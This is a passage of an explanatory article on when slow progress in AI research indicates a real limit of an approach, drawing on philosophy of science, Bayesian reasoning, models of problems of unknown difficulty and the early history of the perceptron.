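# Slow progress as evidence about the limits of an approach in AI research

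## The inference from a stall to a limit

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) divides into approaches, families of methods that share a central idea. One approach is to write knowledge into a computer as logical rules, and another is to have the computer adjust itself to fit examples. People judge an approach by its progress toward a goal, a stated result such as transcribing speech as accurately as a human typist. Since the field began in the 1950s, many lines of work have gone through a stall, a period in which added effort or resources bring little or no measured progress. Defenders of the approach then tend to ask for more time, while critics tend to conclude that it has met a limit, a property of the approach that keeps it from reaching the goal with any realistic amount of effort or resources, however well people carry it out.

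A field that misjudges whether a stall reflects a limit can drop a method a few years before it would have worked, or spend decades on one that never could. An approach can also have a limit for one goal and be sufficient for another.

The eight cases that follow, from a 1950s neural network to theoretical work on AI safety, were chosen because they are well documented and ended differently. They are not a random sample of stalls, so the share that ended in a limit can't be used to estimate how often stalls in general end that way.

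### Some vocabulary

Most of the cases involve neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the brightness values of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat", by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and passes on a new number. The weights and the network's other adjustable numbers are its parameters. Programmers set these through training rather than by hand. Training repeatedly tries the network on examples, measures its errors and changes the parameters slightly to reduce them. Current language models are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use these models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems.

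"Scaling" can mean giving the same design more computation, data or parameters, or giving a line of research more people, money or time. A laboratory can hire a hundred people to try a hundred small designs without enlarging any of them, while a single engineer can rerun an old design on a machine a thousand times faster. A report that an approach was scaled up and still failed may therefore mean that a larger system failed or that a larger research effort did.

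### The missing premise

In its bare form the argument from a stall runs:

Premise 1: Much work has gone into approach A.

Premise 2: The work has not reached goal G.

Conclusion: Approach A cannot reach goal G.

This argument is not valid as it stands. Both premises were true of every approach that succeeded after a long delay, just before it succeeded. The argument needs the further premise that if A could reach G, this much work would have got there by now. With that premise, the conclusion follows by modus tollens (if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P).

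The difficulty then lies entirely in the added premise, which assumes that the researchers were competent, that they had enough time and data, that a capable approach would solve the problem with this much work, and that their measure would have registered success. These are auxiliary assumptions, conditions besides the approach itself that must hold for an attempt to succeed. If any of them is false, the stall can be explained without a limit. A stall therefore has at least five possible explanations, which are a limit of the approach and the failure of each of these four assumptions.

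An invented example shows how all five can fit the same facts. A laboratory wants software that reads handwritten prescriptions as well as a pharmacist does, and sets a goal of 99 per cent correct on a benchmark of 1,000 slips. Its approach is to have a neural network identify each letter separately, from a small patch of the image, and write the letters out in order. The score is 85 per cent after two years and 92 per cent after four. The laboratory then doubles its staff, but two years later the score is still 92 per cent.

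| Explanation | What might be true at the laboratory | What would bring it to light |
|---|---|---|
| The approach is limited | In joined-up writing the same stroke can belong to an "n" or a "u", and only the rest of the word settles which | The errors fall on ambiguous letters and persist in networks of every size |
| People carried it out badly | A fault in the scanning software wipes out decimal points | Another team rebuilds the system from scratch and scores higher |
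| Too little effort or data went in | The training examples include few of the rarer drug names | The score rises when the laboratory adds more of them |
| The problem is hard for every approach | About 80 of the slips are illegible, and pharmacists who receive such slips telephone the doctor | Pharmacists who see only the slips also score about 92 |
| The measure is wrong | The clerks who typed the answer key misread about 70 slips | A second group of clerks disagrees with the key |

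In the faulty answer key, 7 per cent of the answers are wrong, so a network that had already reached the goal of 99 per cent accuracy would score about 92 per cent, and a perfect one would score 93. The laboratory would mistake its success for a stall.

Several of the explanations can also be true at once, which makes them harder to test one at a time. If the training data are thin and the answer key is also faulty, the laboratory may double its data, see hardly any change in the score, and wrongly rule out a shortage of data. If the problem is hard for every approach, it may be true that this approach cannot reach the goal, but that is no reason to switch to a rival. The comparison with the pharmacists is valuable because it can help show whether the problem is that hard. A rival system that reaches 99 per cent would also help, although its success would leave open whether the letter-by-letter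 method could have done the same with better data or cleaner scans.

### Three kinds of limit

Even if the approach is at fault, the problem can lie in different places, and more resources affect each one differently. In *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026) distinguish what a system can represent, what it can learn from a finite amount of data, and what training can find with the available computation. People often conflate these in informal discussion.

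A limit on representation means that no setting of the parameters produces the behaviour people want, so more data and longer training cannot help. The best-known example comes from a theorem about the perceptron, an early network with a single layer of adjustable weights. Such a proof covers only the design it describes. The perceptron theorem does not carry over to networks with several layers, so whether it shows a limit of "the approach" depends on whether that term means the one design or the whole family.

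Limits on learning from data concern how many examples a system needs before it does well on new ones. Learning theory gives exact answers for simple tasks in which the system sorts inputs into two classes. Let d be the size of the largest set of inputs that a family of rules can label in every possible combination (the family's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility). If some rule in the family fits the task perfectly, then the number of examples that guarantees an error rate below ε, except with a small probability δ, grows in proportion to

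(d + log(1/δ)) / ε.

If no rule fits perfectly, coming within ε of the best available rule takes a number of examples proportional to

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Halving ε therefore roughly doubles the data needed in the favourable setting and quadruples it in the other. These guarantees cover the worst case, and many practical problems need less data. Still, they give a reason to expect that equal additions of data will bring shrinking gains, so results can level off well before the approach reaches any limit in principle. Whether the approach is limited in practice then depends on the cost of the additional data.

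Finally, training may fail to find good parameters even when they exist and the data is ample. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar cite a 1992 theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about a network with only two units in its middle layer and one at the output. Deciding whether any weights make this network classify a given set of examples correctly is NP-complete, which means computer scientists believe no fast method can solve every instance of the problem. This theorem also concerns the worst case, so it does not show that the networks people actually train are hard to train. But it does rule out assuming that training will find a solution just because one exists. A stall of this kind can end abruptly and at little expense when someone changes the training procedure but keeps the central idea.

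Even a real mathematical barrier seldom explains a historical stall by itself. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* examines the two periods, in the mid-1970s and around 1990, when funding for AI and confidence in it fell. It argues that formal barriers made the leading approaches of those years fragile, and that hardware, economics, programming practice and the choice of benchmarks also shaped events.

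### Duhem's problem

Long before AI existed, the French physicist Pierre Duhem described the same difficulty in tracing a failure to its cause. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (English translation 1954), he argued that a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone, because a prediction follows only from a group of hypotheses, including those about the instruments. When the prediction fails, the physicist learns that at least one of them is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed" (quoted in *Five Duhemian Theses*, 1975).

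In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path they had computed with Newton's theory of gravitation. They kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where the calculations had put it. The philosopher Donald Gillies uses this episode to illustrate Duhem's point. Mercury also strayed from its computed path, and astronomers could again propose an unseen body, but nobody found one that could account for the discrepancy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), the anomaly stood for decades until Einstein's theory of gravitation explained it. In that case the fault was in Newton's theory. The two failures looked much the same until people searched for the missing body.

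The wait can be very long. If the Earth circles the Sun, the nearer stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over a year. Copernicus published his system in 1543, but the shift was too small for astronomers' instruments to detect until 1838. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend drew a general lesson from cases like this in "Consolations for the Specialist", an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). He wrote that a new theory and the auxiliary sciences needed to test it rarely develop in step, and that a clash with the facts may show only that the theory is "out of phase" with the rest of science. An AI method can likewise arrive before the computers or data sets it needs.

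Taken by itself, though, Duhem's point proves too much. If defenders of an approach can always blame some auxiliary assumption, no amount of failure counts against the approach, and they can continue with it indefinitely.

### Lakatos's research programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to say when it is reasonable to blame the auxiliary assumptions. He proposed judging research programmes instead of single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that keep a fixed core and revise the assumptions around it. The core of the Newtonian programme was the laws of motion and gravitation. Assumptions about the number, masses and positions of the heavenly bodies formed what Lakatos called a protective belt around that core. When a prediction fails, researchers change the belt and leave the core alone. A good programme also contains hints about which changes to try. For example,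 if a planet departed from its predicted orbit, the hint for a Newtonian was to look for another mass nearby.

Lakatos judged a programme by what its revisions achieve. In his 1971 essay "History of Science and its Rational Reconstructions", he called a programme progressive as long as it keeps predicting new facts with some success. Newton's programme was progressive in this sense. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to work out when a comet would return, and it came back on time. A programme is degenerating when it only explains away its failures, or explains after the event what a rival has already found, and no longer makes new predictions that come true. Lakatos's favourite example was Marxism. Its early forecasts, such as a first socialist revolution in the most industrialised country, had failed, and in his view its defenders had since produced only explanations of the failures. He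 also counted a programme as degenerating if it survived through repairs unconnected with its own plan of work, even if those repairs happened to predict something new.

In AI, the core is the central idea of an approach, for instance that a network trained on enough examples will acquire the skill in question. The belt includes the size of the network, the training settings and the choice of data. A team that correctly predicts what a larger network will be able to do has made some progress, even if its final goal is still distant. But if the team responds to every disappointment with a new reason why the last test was unfair, and none of these reasons leads to a correct prediction, its record is poor, however plausible the reasons sound.

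Another of Lakatos's observations applies to fields that stay busy during a stall. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had set out to show how facts partly confirm scientific theories. Each attempt raised sub-problems, and solving some of them raised more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos thought that Carnap had ended up with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. The work kept producing results, but they led away from the original question. Lakatos did not object to changing the question, provided the new one was at least as interesting as the old. Counting publications will not reveal this kind of stall, because a field can keep publishing without getting closer to its goal.

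The label "degenerating" can be wrong. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's help, applied it to the environmentalist programme in intelligence research, which attributes differences in test scores between groups to their environments. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence of very large rises in scores from one generation to the next within the same populations. Heredity could not account for these rises, and the environmentalist programme moved ahead of its hereditarian rival.

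### Feyerabend's objection

Lakatos accepted that such reversals happen. He wrote that one can be wise only after the event, and that a side that lags badly may still make a comeback. But *Reconstructing Lakatos* (Motterlini, 2001) quotes early handwritten notes in which he listed eight steps in the life of a theory, ending with "After saturation point: rejection." By 1970 he had decided that there is no natural saturation point, because nobody can foresee what people will still invent to defend an idea.

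Feyerabend objected to Lakatos that a standard that allows a programme time to develop has practical force only if it comes with a time limit. Otherwise nobody knows when to apply it, since what looks like degeneration may be the start of a much longer advance. But he argued that any limit is open to the same objection as hasty rejection: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

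Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused appraisal with advice. He meant his method for judging a programme's record, not for deciding what to work on. A researcher may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as the researcher does not deny its poor public record or underestimate the risk. Lakatos added that this gave less licence than it seemed to, because he thought editors should refuse to publish people who cling to such a programme and research foundations should refuse to fund them.

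That last addition weakens the reply. The distinction between appraisal and advice works well for a researcher who is free to gamble, but an editor or a foundation has to act. A foundation that refuses money has chosen a date to give up, and Lakatos offers no rule for choosing it. He conceded that such decisions call for common sense and may be controversial. According to Motterlini, Feyerabend retorted that Lakatos was strengthening his standards through institutional pressure and not through argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no developed answer in Lakatos's surviving letters and treats the problem as open.

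The objection undermines rules that set a time for giving up, but someone can think a limit somewhat more likely after each unproductive year, and less likely after a prediction comes true, without setting such a time. How much more likely the limit becomes depends on how probable the stall would have been if the approach were sound. Lakatos's categories do not measure that probability, which probability models of failure are meant to estimate.

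## How much a failure should change belief

Bayes's rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence comes in. As Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, states it, the probability of a hypothesis H after someone learns evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, the probability that the person gave hypothesis H before seeing the evidence E. P(E | H) is the probability of seeing E if H is true, and P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of H after seeing E. In a comparison of two hypotheses, P(E) cancels out, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of their values of P(E | H).

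Suppose someone thinks an approach has a 20 per cent chance of having a limit (odds of 1 to 4), and that a limit would make a stall certain. If half of all sound approaches would also have stalled by this point, the stall doubles the odds to 2 to 4, and the probability of a limit rises to 33 per cent. If only one sound approach in ten would have stalled, the odds rise tenfold to 10 to 4, and the probability rises to 71 per cent. Nobody can look up how often sound approaches stall, so two people can agree on every fact about a stall and still disagree widely about a limit because they estimate that rate differently.

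### Dividing the blame

In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling applied Bayes's rule to an example of Duhem's problem, the problem of deciding which assumption to blame when a prediction fails. In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982), he examined which of the example's numbers affected the result.

The example concerns the moon, which appears to speed up very slightly over the centuries. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated the effect from Newton's theory, his result matched the observations, and astronomers counted this as a triumph. Then John Couch Adams found a mistake in the calculation. The corrected theory no longer gave the observed figure, yet astronomers treated the mismatch as a minor embarrassment. They kept Newton and gave up an auxiliary assumption, namely that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter.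 (If the Earth turns more slowly, the day lengthens and the moon seems to move faster.)

Dorling argued that this was reasonable rather than dogmatic. He gave the theory a prior of 0.9 and the auxiliary a prior of 0.6, and assumed the two were independent. If both are true, the anomaly cannot occur. If the theory is false and the auxiliary is true, the anomaly has a small probability, shown as 1 unit in the table. If the auxiliary is false, the anomaly is 50 times as likely, whether or not the theory is true.

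| Theory | Auxiliary | Prior | Relative probability of the anomaly | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 50 | 18 | 0.897 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 50 | 2 | 0.100 |

Dividing each product by their total, 20.06, gives the posteriors. Belief in the theory falls from 0.9 to 0.897, and belief in the auxiliary from 0.6 to 0.003.

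Dorling found that the theory's head start explains rather little of this. If the priors are swapped, so that the theory starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9, the anomaly leaves the theory at 0.56 and the auxiliary at 0.067. Most of the effect comes from the factor of 50. Giving up Newton's theory would have done almost nothing to explain the anomaly, because its serious rivals could not explain the moon's steady acceleration either. Most of them ruled out any such acceleration, and those that allowed it tended to make it far too large. Dorling estimated that an astronomer of the time would have given rivals that predicted an effect of the right kind and size only about 2 per cent of the rivals' total probability.

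In an AI version of the example, the theory is that an approach can reach its goal, and the auxiliary is that the training set-up is sound. The priors are still 0.9 and 0.6. Halfway through training, the network's errors suddenly rise sharply and never come down. An inadequate approach would seldom cause this in a sound set-up, because it would be more likely to settle at a mediocre score. A badly chosen training setting often causes it. If the ratio of these two likelihoods is again 50 to 1, the table applies unchanged, and the laboratory should stay confident in the approach and look for the fault in the set-up.

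In a stall, though, training usually runs smoothly and the score levels off below the goal, as one would expect of an approach with a limit. If a limit makes this failure as likely as a faulty set-up does, the factor of 50 drops to 1. Dorling describes this as the situation in a crucial experiment, where a theory and its main rival make opposite predictions. The failure then multiplies the odds on each hypothesis by the probability that the other is false. The odds on the approach fall from 9 to 1 to 3.6 to 1, a probability of 0.78, and belief in the set-up falls from 0.6 to 0.13. The failure counts mostly against the set-up here only because the laboratory began with so much confidence in the approach. With a prior of 0.5 for the approach, the same stall lowers belief in the approach to 0.29 and belief in the set-up to 0.43.

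The astronomers' treatment of Newton's theory is therefore a poor precedent for most defenders of a stalled method. It would help them only if their method had failed in a way that a limit on it would give no reason to expect.

### Testing the set-up separately

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, objected that Dorling's calculation reconstructs a verdict without justifying it. If the theory and the auxiliary are swapped throughout, in the likelihoods as well as the priors, the auxiliary ends up with a probability of 0.897 and the theory with 0.003. Bayes's rule does not determine which assignment is right. Dorling's check with exchanged priors doesn't fully answer this objection, because someone who disputes the verdict can also dispute the factor of 50. Mayo also questioned the prior of 0.9, which leaves only 0.1 for every other theory, including those nobody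 has thought of.

Mayo also distinguishes having evidence that an auxiliary is false from lacking good evidence that it is true, a distinction that carries over well to AI. A prior of 0.6 describes an assumption that nobody has tested properly. In Mayo's view, the anomaly shows at most that astronomers could not rule out an error in the auxiliary, yet a posterior of 0.003 amounts to declaring the auxiliary false. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that has never checked its training set-up can claim that its approach has not yet had a fair test, but not that it has found the fault.

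Mayo's remedy is what she calls "separate researches" into the auxiliary. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars during a solar eclipse to test Einstein's prediction that the sun bends light, and one set of results disagreed with the prediction. Arthur Eddington and others blamed a distorted mirror. Eddington believed in Einstein's theory, which made the theory's opponents more suspicious of this explanation. But a detailed analysis of the data, which did not depend on anyone's opinion of the theory, eventually pointed to the mirror.

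Someone who uses Bayes's rule can accept all this, since the result of a separate test changes the prior for the auxiliary. Suppose the laboratory runs the same code on a task that the approach has already mastered elsewhere, and another team rebuilds the system and gets the same score. Without these checks, confidence in the set-up was 0.6, and a score that levelled off lowered belief in the approach from 0.9 to 0.78. If the checks raise confidence in the set-up to 0.95, the same stall lowers belief in the approach to 0.31. If they raise it to 0.99, belief in the approach falls to 0.08. The checks account for the whole difference. Hartmann, who defends Bayesian methods, doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Lakatos. The solution is indeed a weak way to assign blame by itself, but it does show how much a test of the set-up can change belief in the approach.

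### Searching without knowing the difficulty

Even with a faultless set-up, a sound approach can fail because people have not worked on it for long enough. Hartmann discusses a related argument, made by some physicists and philosophers, that string theory gains support from the failure to find an alternative despite much effort. In 2015 Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger proved that such a failure raises the probability of the theory under fairly weak conditions. People must be unsure how many alternatives exist, and a larger number must make it easier to find one and less likely that the theory is true. By similar reasoning, failure to find a working version of an AI approach is some evidence that few or none exist. But the theorem gives only the direction of the change in belief, and the size of the change depends on how long a successful search would have taken.

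In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a simple way to estimate this in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. The article deals with problems such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a precise description of human values, where people do not know the difficulty even to within a factor of ten. In the model, each problem has a threshold D. People solve it completely once their total effort reaches D, and not at all before. They do not know D, but they can name a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y, and they spread their belief evenly between the two on a logarithmic scale. The chance of success before effort reaches z is then

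ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Within the range, every doubling of total effort brings the same chance of success. Cotton-Barratt offered this assumption as an approximation for cases of deep ignorance, in which no tenfold range of difficulty holds more than about 30 per cent of the probability.

The formula assumes that a solution exists, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledged in a comment under the article. One way to allow for a limit is to start with a 50 per cent chance that the approach cannot reach the goal. If it can, this example puts the difficulty between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years (one researcher-year is one person working full time for a year), with a quarter of the probability in each of the four tenfold steps. After failure up to effort z, the probability that the approach can reach the goal is (1 − F)/(2 − F), where F is the result of the formula.

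| Researcher-years without success | Probability that the approach can reach the goal | Chance that one more researcher-year succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | about 1 in 180 |
| 100 | 43% | about 1 in 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 33% | about 1 in 14,000 |
| 10,000 | 20% | about 1 in 115,000 |

These probabilities fall more slowly than many people would expect. How long a stall has lasted matters much less than how many people worked on the method during it. Three people who work on a method for 33 years put in about 100 researcher-years, and their failure lowers the probability only from 50 to 43 per cent. Two thousand people put in 10,000 researcher-years in five years, and their failure lowers it from 50 to 20 per cent.

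The result depends heavily on the upper bound, which is hard to defend with evidence. If the greatest plausible difficulty were 10 million researcher-years, failure after 10,000 would leave a 33 per cent chance that the approach can work. If it were 20,000, the same failure would leave about 8 per cent. A critic and a defender of an approach can therefore agree about its whole history and still disagree about its prospects because they assume different upper bounds.

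The amount of ground a researcher-year covers also varies. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analysed 7.2 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025. They measured how unevenly attention was spread over the main keywords in the abstracts, and found that it had become much more concentrated since 2017. In their view, 10,000 researchers who converge on one way of working explore fewer than 10,000 directions. Concentrated keywords are only indirect evidence of duplicated work, but the correction for it could be large. If 10,000 researcher-years covered no more ground than 1,000 independent ones, the probability in the table would be 33 per cent instead of 20 per cent.

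The model's most serious omission is partial progress. Effort short of the threshold achieves nothing, so after 1,000 researcher-years the model assigns the same 33 per cent to a programme that has halved its error rate every two years and to one whose error rate has not changed for a decade. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that people usually know more than just that they have not succeeded. For instance, nobody thinks that spending another $100 today will produce a working fusion reactor today. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a later forum post by finm (2024), uses the same model and lists partial solutions first among the things it misses.

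Partial progress is hard to add up, because solved sub-problems can be a poor guide to the remaining work. Cotton-Barratt warned that nearly all the difficulty may lie in a single sub-question. But a near miss can count in favour of an approach. Dorling's example is the Einstein–de Haas experiment, in which physicists tested whether magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The predicted effect appeared, but its size was wrong by a factor of two. Physicists still took the result as strong support, because hardly any rival explanation gave a reason to expect an effect so close to the prediction. Relativistic quantum mechanics later accounted for the missing factor. Similarly, a network that scores 80 per cent on a benchmark where its critics expected 20 may make its approach more credible, even if the goal was 95.

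### A bad idea or a hard problem

Researchers are seldom limited to one approach, and the result of trying a second can change what they should believe about the first. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Nicholas Wu, 2026) models this. A solver can pay a fixed cost at any time to come up with a new approach. Each approach is either valid or flawed, independently of the others, and a flawed one never succeeds. The problem is either easy or hard, and its difficulty is the same for every approach, so work on any valid approach leads to success at a high rate if the problem is easy and at a low rate if it is hard. The solver sees only whether they have succeeded. In one of Wu's examples, a computer scientist wants an AI model to have a new ability but doesn't know which network design could produce it or how large the model would have to be.

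Suppose that an approach is equally likely to be valid or flawed, and that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. Suppose also that a valid approach succeeds at a rate of 1 a year on an easy problem and 0.1 a year on a hard one, while a flawed approach never succeeds. The chance that a valid approach fails for three years is e⁻³, or about 0.05, on an easy problem and e⁻⁰·³, or about 0.74, on a hard one, for an average of 0.395. After three years without success, the probability that the approach is valid is therefore 0.395/1.395, or about 28 per cent. If the solver knew that the problem was easy, the probability would be 0.05/1.05, or about 5 per cent. Much of the apparent evidence against the approach is therefore evidence that the problem is hard, the probability of which rises from 50 to 62 per cent.

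Now the solver sets the first approach aside and spends three years on a second, again without success.

| | After three years on the first approach | After three more years on the second |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the problem is hard | 62% | 73% |
| Probability that the first approach is valid | 28% | 32% |
| Expected rate of success on the first approach, per year | 0.0444 | 0.0439 |
| Expected rate of success on an untried approach, per year | 0.219 | 0.170 |

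The second failure makes the first approach more credible, even though nobody has done further work on it, because the first failure is now more likely to have been due to the difficulty of the problem. But the expected rate of success on the first approach still falls. Wu notes that this always happens in this situation, since a valid approach to a hard problem succeeds only slowly. In this example the rate falls by about 1 per cent, while the expected rate on an untried approach falls by more than 20 per cent.

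That difference explains why the best policy goes back to abandoned approaches. The solver dropped the first approach when looking for a new idea had just become worthwhile. After the second approach has failed for equally long, a new idea has lost more of its value than the old approaches have. The solver therefore divides the work between the two old approaches for a while before looking for a third. Each later round requires more work on every existing approach before it is worth looking for another. In one case that Wu calculates, the solver spends 1.06 units of time on each of two approaches, returns to both for a further 0.13, and then moves to a third. If the solver knew the difficulty from the start, failure on one approach would not change its estimate of the others, and the best policy would never go back.

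The model makes returning to a discarded idea seem less stubborn, but some of its conclusions depend on generous assumptions. The solver loses nothing by working except time and whatever each new idea requires, so it never has a reason to give up and do something else. Partly for this reason, it keeps generating new approaches as long as a hard problem is solvable, though Wu finds that it stops looking for new ones after a finite number if a hard problem is impossible. The model also assumes that approaches are independent and equally promising at the outset. Real AI methods often share software, data and ideas, so a single fault can undermine several of them. Wu reports that the main results still hold when approaches are somewhat correlated, and that differences in initial promise can make it worthwhile to return to old approaches even when the difficulty is known.

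### Belief and the decision to continue

Lower belief in an approach is not by itself a reason to stop working on it. A solver in Wu's model may be fairly sure that an approach is flawed and still do best to work on it, if a new one would require too much for what it offers. Philosophers of science similarly distinguish between accepting a theory and pursuing it, a distinction that Fischer, in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, traces to Larry Laudan. Some nineteenth-century chemists used the atomic theory in their research without accepting it as true. Nyrup develops a decision-theoretic account of when a hypothesis is worth pursuing, based on what the American philosopher C. S. Peirce called the economy of research. Fischer applies the idea of pursuitworthiness to particle colliders, where people must also weigh cost, expected precision and potential for innovation, and where one decision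 can shape a field's work for decades.

In Cotton-Barratt's model, failure can affect a funding decision much more than it affects belief in the approach. Between 100 and 10,000 researcher-years of failure, the probability that the approach can reach the goal drops by about half, from 43 to 20 per cent, while the chance that one more researcher-year succeeds drops by a factor of about 70. The second drop matters more to a funder deciding whether to pay for another year.

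Even at 1 chance in 115,000, another researcher-year is worthwhile if a solution is worth more than 115,000 researcher-years, which is conceivable for a very valuable goal with no better route to it. finm uses the term "moderate fatalism" for a related attitude, in which a person thinks their own work is very unlikely to make the difference but still finds the small chance worth the effort. However, the same researcher-year has other uses, and an approach with a 43 per cent chance of being possible is a bad choice if a rival approach offers more for the same money.

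This also answers part of Feyerabend's complaint that nobody can say when to stop waiting. The right time depends on the value of the goal, the cost of the work and the alternatives, which differ between a curious individual and a foundation. People who agree on how likely a limit is can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to continue.

### When each step costs more than the last

People often notice a slowdown when each improvement to an approach takes more people and money than the one before, and they conclude that the approach is nearing its limit. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) showed that this rise in effort is common where progress continues. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014 the rate of doubling stayed roughly constant, while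 the research effort behind it grew 18-fold. By the paper's measure, output per researcher fell by 6.8 per cent a year over that period.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates research effort in the semiconductor industry by adding up the research spending of some 40 semiconductor firms and equipment makers and dividing it by the wage of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. The increase ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold depending on which spending counts as relevant, so the exact growth in research effort is uncertain, though it clearly rose. The paper finds similar declines in research productivity elsewhere, including about 5 per cent a year for research on crop yields.

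By itself, such a rise in cost is weak evidence that an approach is near its limit, as Bayes's rule shows. Suppose that costs rise for every approach near its limit and for 90 per cent of approaches with a long future (an assumed figure, as nobody has counted). Observing a rise would then multiply the odds of a nearby limit by 1/0.9, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to about 53 per cent.

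Part of the rise may also come from the choice of unit. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips had gone through about 25 doublings since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added tens of millions of times as many transistors as the first. The commenter finds it odd to treat constant percentage growth as normal and then call ideas "harder" to find when sustaining that growth takes more people. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) notes other grounds for dispute, including flawed measurement and the possibility that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce. AI benchmarks have the same problem with units. A system that improves from 90 to 95 per cent gains only five points, perhaps fewer than in earlier years, but it halves its errors.

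Lu and colleagues looked for signs that the effects of AI breakthroughs fade. They treated each noun that appears steadily in paper abstracts as an idea and counted how many were in use. The number rose to a new high after AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and again after the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. It later fell both times, and it fell further after the Transformer. They consider the evidence for the years since 2022 too thin for a firm claim. Nouns are a crude measure of ideas. But AlexNet and the Transformer are both neural networks, so the decline after AlexNet came before a large advance within the same family of methods and was at most a sign that one design was exhausted.

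How fast the required research effort grows is more informative than the fact that it grows. An 18-fold increase over 43 years means that each doubling of chip density took only about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before, and a growing industry could afford that for decades. If each doubling had taken twice as many researchers as the last, the eleventh would have needed 1,024 times as many as the first, and the approach would soon have become too expensive to continue, even without a physical limit.

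## Neural networks from the perceptron to 2012

Research on neural networks stalled in the mid-1960s and again in the 1990s, and both times most AI researchers turned to other methods. A theorem about one simple design helped to justify the first shift, because many people thought it applied to neural networks in general. The second stall was largely due to problems with how the networks were trained, which researchers later fixed without giving up the central idea.

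### Rosenblatt's perceptron

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in 1958 and built one as a machine, the Mark I, which learned to sort simple images. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a grid of 20 by 20 light sensors connected to 512 association units, each wired to at most 40 sensors. The association units fed eight output units. The wiring from the sensors to the association units was fixed, and training changed only the weights between the association units and the outputs, so the machine had a single layer of adjustable weights.

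An output unit adds a constant b to the weighted sum of its inputs, and outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 if it is negative. If it outputs 0 when the correct output is 1, the training rule adds the input to the weights, and in the opposite case it subtracts the input. In 1962 Albert Novikoff proved that this rule eventually stops making mistakes if some setting of the weights separates the two classes. The number of mistakes is at most (R/γ)², where R is the length of the longest input vector and γ is the distance from the best dividing boundary to the nearest example, so if R is ten times γ, the machine makes at most 100 mistakes.

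For some tasks no such weights exist. The simplest is exclusive-or, in which the answer should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ would have to meet four conditions:

| Inputs | Correct answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | b < 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 |

Adding the first and last conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. Adding the middle two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. They cannot both be true, so no weights satisfy all four conditions, and a single unit can get at most three of the four cases right.

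One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This hidden unit sends a 1 only when both inputs are 1. The output unit adds the two inputs, subtracts twice the hidden unit's signal, and outputs 1 if the result exceeds 0.5. The four results are 0, 1, 1 and 0, as required. Researchers knew this well before the perceptron fell out of favour. In a 1961 article that Olazaran quotes, Hawkins wrote that networks with several layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate layers.

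### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied the mathematics of single-layer machines for several years. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967), they began to classify geometrical properties by the type of computation they require. They published the book *Perceptrons* in 1969.

The machine in the book resembles Rosenblatt's, with fixed association units below one layer of adjustable weights. If the association units were unrestricted, the machine could compute anything, since a builder could add one unit for every possible picture. Minsky and Papert therefore limited the number of inputs to each unit. They called this limit the machine's order, and asked which tasks a machine of fixed order could still perform as the picture grew.

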